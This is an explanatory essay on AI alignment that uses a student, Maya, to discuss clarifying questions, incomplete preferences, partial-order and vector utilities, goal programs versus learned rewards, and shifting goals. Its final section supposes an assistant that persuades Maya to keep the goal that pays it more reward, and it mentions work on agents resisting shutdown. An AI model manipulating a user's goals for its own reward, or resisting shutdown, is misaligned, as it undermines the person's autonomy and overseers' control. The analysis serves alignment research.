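On the evening before an exam, Maya could revise or watch a film. Revising gives a higher expected score under all three programs, so the assistant can recommend it without knowing which one she meant. Choosing between an easy and a hard set of courses is more difficult:

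| Expected score | Grades | Learning | Passing | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy courses | 90 | 20 | 100 | 71 |
| Hard courses | 70 | 80 | 90 | 77 |
| Best choice under each program | 90 | 80 | 100 | 89 |

The easy courses do better under Grades and Passing, which have a combined probability of 70%. The hard courses still have the higher average because they do so much better under Learning.

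If Maya said which program she meant, the assistant could make the best choice for that program and expect 89 points instead of 77. The question is therefore worth 12 points, and the assistant should ask if interrupting her costs less than that. In general, with $w_n$ for the probability of program $n$ and $G_n(a)$ for its expected score after action $a$, a question that reveals the right program is worth

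$$\sum_n w_n \max_a G_n(a) \;-\; \max_a \sum_n w_n\, G_n(a)$$

On the evening before the exam this comes to zero, since revising is best whatever she answers.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) calculates the value of acting in the same way, by averaging the expected reward over weighted interpretations of a request. *MIGU* (2026), which concerns robots that handle objects, instead multiplies the probability of the most likely interpretation by the reward for success. That makes sense when a robot has to decide which of three cups someone wants, because each interpretation requires a different action. For Maya's revision, this method would count only half the reward, even though revising is right under every program.

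A question can also reveal a lot about a user's goal without helping with the current decision. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewards a model for asking questions whose answers raise the probability it assigns to the user's true goal. By that measure, asking Maya the evening before the exam what she means by "do well" could score highly, although the answer wouldn't change what she should do that night. The answer might help with later decisions, so the value of a question depends on how far ahead the assistant looks.

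Language models don't reliably ask clarifying questions at the right times. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model had to work out which of several candidates a speaker was referring to. Without special training, it asked in 51.9% of the episodes that needed no question and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. A better method made over 99% of its decisions by one rule, asking while more than one candidate was left. Maya's assistant could never stop asking under that rule, because someone can always think of another reading of "do well".

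A system can use a person's behaviour to narrow down their possible goals without asking a question. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model receives a vague command such as "Stay away", a demonstration, and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration curves around a table, the model can infer that the person meant "Stay away from the table". Similarly, if Maya took hard courses last year when easy ones were available, Learning is more likely to be her goal.

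Averaging over programs requires a common scale. Suppose Learning returned a score from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100. It would rank Maya's options as before, so in Abel and Ho's terms it would express the same goal. But the weighted averages would be 65.6 for the easy courses and 55.4 for the hard ones, which would reverse the recommendation. Maya's sentence doesn't specify how much a point under one program is worth under another, so someone has to decide.

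Maya may also reply that she meant all three. A distribution over programs treats one of them as correct and the rest as mistakes, which is the wrong model if she wants both high marks and lasting knowledge. Asking her more questions about what she meant won't remove the conflict between those goals.

### When neither option is better

Some conflicts between goals are easy to put into a program. If Maya would give up one mark for every two extra topics she remembers, a weighted sum expresses her goal. Two goals are incomparable when a person has no such exchange rate between them.

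Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Neither choice may be better, yet they aren't equally good either. If they were, an extra €10 for moving would make it the better choice, and it doesn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, and cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people's preferences are incomplete.

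The philosopher Ruth Chang has long questioned whether any two options can be ranked as better, worse or equal. In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann showed that without the completeness axiom, but under his other conditions, there is still a utility function that gives the preferred option a higher number whenever there is a preference. But a higher number no longer means that the option is preferred. The function might give drama a 7 and physics a 6 when Maya has no preference between them, and an assistant that maximized it would steer her towards drama every time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that AI systems could push people into careers this way before they have formed a preference.

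Defenders of completeness reply that someone with gaps in their preferences can be exploited. Suppose Maya has a place in physics and someone offers to swap it for drama. She accepts, since she doesn't prefer physics. Then they offer her physics again, but with a worse timetable. She has no preference between that and drama either, so she accepts again, and now has a worse version of what she started with.

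Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Elliott Thornley's reply that an agent can avoid the trap by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, Maya would refuse the second swap because she had already given up the better physics place. Following the rule requires a record of past offers, which a goal program could keep.

### What a program could return instead of one number

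A program could return Maya's marks and lasting knowledge as a vector, with (90, 20) for the easy courses and (70, 80) for the hard ones. A third set at (65, 75) is worse than the hard courses on both counts, so the assistant can discard it. The vectors don't rank the other two. When learning, an agent can estimate each component separately and, if Maya later chooses weights, rescore the policies it already has. But it needs policies for many trade-offs. Ten independent choices between two incomparable options allow 1,024 combinations, and the agent may not be able to discard any of them.

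A partial order is more general, because it can record that one option is better than another without giving either a number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention two compact ways to write one. An interval-valued utility might give the easy courses 65 to 80 points and the hard ones 70 to 85. On a cautious reading, the two are unranked because their intervals overlap, but both rank above an option with 40 to 60 points. A conditional preference network stores rules such as "for maths, mornings are better than afternoons, other things being equal".

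An agent with a partial order, which leaves some options unranked against each other, can choose any option that no other option beats. Learning is harder, since most algorithms look for the action with the highest value, and the one used to train language models on rubrics compares each reward with a group average. Unranked options may have neither a highest value nor an average. The agent can keep several candidates, but a designer who wants to use standard methods has to rank the unranked options, which means inventing preferences that the person doesn't have.

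A priority ordering does produce a decision, for example by putting marks first and using Maya's interest in a subject only to break ties. This suits goals with absolute priorities, but it misrepresents a gap, because it treats any difference in marks as more important than any amount of interest. In learning, estimated values almost never tie exactly, so the lower priority would have no effect unless the designer counted small differences as ties.

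That tolerance can create a cycle. Suppose differences of up to five marks count as ties, and Maya expects 70 marks in art, 74 in biology and 78 in chemistry. She finds art the most interesting and chemistry the least. Art then beats biology on interest, biology beats chemistry on interest, and chemistry beats art on marks. The designer could instead keep every subject within five marks of the best one and pick the most interesting of those, which is biology. But if the school cancels chemistry, the same rule selects art, even though chemistry wasn't the subject it had selected before.

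Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a three-stage model of how people handle such choices. People first evaluate the options separately by different values, such as learning or health. They then weigh these evaluations against one another as far as the context allows, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, they act on the resulting order. The model describes human decisions and isn't meant as a design for AI systems, but it keeps evaluations and trade-offs separate, whereas a weighted sum merges them into one number with no record of the reasons for the weights.

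### The reasons behind a preference

Even a complete and accurate ranking of someone's preferences may leave out the reasons for them. Suppose Maya prefers physics to drama. She may like difficult problems, or she may want to be in class with her best friend, who is taking physics. The preference is the same in both cases, but if the friend switches to drama, Maya will want to follow only if the friend was her reason. An assistant that has recorded her preference without the reason can't tell which class she would choose after the friend switches.

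Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' central argument against treating preferences as basic is that people construct them from reasons and values, and a utility function keeps only the result. Many of those reasons involve what philosophers call thick concepts, such as health, humour or honesty, which both describe and evaluate something. "Preferred" is a thin concept because it conveys only that one thing ranks above another.

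Their other main objection is that expected utility theory explains how to satisfy preferences but not which preferences are acceptable. A student whose teachers have always discouraged her from maths may sincerely prefer to avoid it, and an assistant that satisfied this preference perfectly could still serve her poorly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want AI systems to follow norms suited to their social roles, such as those of a good assistant, and want the people affected to negotiate these norms.

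They accept rewards in some cases. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they will usually trade quality against cost, or time against comfort, and a single number can represent the result. Problems arise when designers apply that number outside the context in which people made the trade-offs.

Goal programs look like a natural remedy, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list them among the promising alternatives, along with temporal logic and reward machines. A program can include a norm directly. The rule that the assistant may share Maya's marks only with her consent is short in LTL:

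$$\Box(\text{share} \to \text{consent})$$

A sceptic can reply that this only shifts the difficulty to defining "consent". Has Maya consented if she ticked a box on her first day at school, or if her parents told her to agree? A programmer could define consent as informed, voluntary and given by someone able to decide, but each of those terms raises the same kind of question. "Harm" is just as hard to define, since a bad mark may upset Maya but help her choose a better subject later.

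Predicates such as "the person consented" are harder to ground than "the ball is in the bin". Someone can check a camera's judgment about the ball by looking in the bin, but people who know all the facts may still disagree about whether a person consented. Researchers then have no agreed set of correct labels for estimating a consent classifier's error rate.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that evaluative words need more than a simple detector. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, an observer has to estimate what the other person wanted and whether the action brought it closer. They suggest that language models could supply approximate meanings for such words within a more structured model of human reasoning. This would probably cover many everyday cases, but a language model can return a precise boundary where the speaker had none in mind, as Codex's threshold for "pretty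 strong" illustrates.

As the sceptic says, a richer language doesn't settle what consent is. But a learned reward must also reflect some view of consent, mixed in with everything else it has learned. With an explicit predicate, Maya's parents and her school can agree on the rule while arguing about whether the box she ticked counts as consent. Their decision then applies to every goal that uses the word, which is useful unless the decision is wrong.

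### Goals that change

Halfway through the year, Maya decides to apply to art school. If her goal is written as a program, she or the assistant can double the weight of her art marks without changing the other clauses. If the assistant instead learned a reward from her past choices, it needs new examples, and further training may also change its judgements about things unrelated to art.

The evidence that this makes programs easier to revise is thin. Wong and colleagues describe the models their system builds as visible and editable, but their examples don't measure how well people edit them. People in the experiments approved temporal-logic constraints that allowed a loss, which suggests that many edits would have effects that the people making them didn't foresee. A convincing test would ask people to convey the same change of mind, either by editing a program or by giving a reward model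 new comparisons, then measure the errors in old and new situations.

Learned rewards can also keep values separate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe methods that train one reward model for each value and combine the models with weights that depend on the context. These weights are as easy to change as weights in a program, so some of the advantage of programs may come from separating values rather than from representing them symbolically. A program still makes it easier to add an entirely new rule, if the predicates it needs already exist.

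In either format, a policy trained on the old goal will carry on as before unless it takes the goal as an input and has learned to follow goals like the new one.

The assistant may also have to detect an unannounced change of goal. Suppose each of Maya's choices favours one program, Grades or Learning, over the other by 3 to 1, and her last twelve choices all favoured Grades. The odds for Grades are then $3^{12}$, or about 531,000 to 1. If she switches to Learning, an assistant that assumes a fixed goal needs thirteen choices in the other direction before Learning becomes more likely. An assistant that allows a 5% chance of a switch between choices needs only three. A distribution over programs can handle revision well, but only if it includes the possibility that the goal changes.

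Recognizing that a person's goals have changed doesn't show whether an assistant should go along with the change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish cases where people learn more about what they already wanted from cases where their values themselves change, through drift, deliberate effort or pressure from their surroundings. In the first case, an assistant can aim for what the person would want if better informed. In the second, the later preferences may not be better informed than the earlier ones. The edited program looks the same whether Maya chose art school after careful thought or because a teacher discouraged her.

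The pressure could also come from the assistant. Suppose it receives up to 10 points a day while Maya's goal is Grades and up to 4 while her goal is Learning. If it maximizes its total over the year, it has an incentive to persuade her to keep Grades as her goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show that this incentive remains even when the reward depends explicitly on the current context, because the agent still adds up rewards across contexts.

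Their proposed solution deliberately leaves some outcomes incomparable. The agent would have complete preferences among outcomes in which Maya's goals change in the same way at the same times, and no preference between outcomes in which her goals change differently. It would work towards whatever goal she currently had, without a consistent reason to influence her next one. Thornley and colleagues have described a method for the related problem of training an agent not to resist or seek its own shutdown, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues caution that the method may not carry over to changes of goal.
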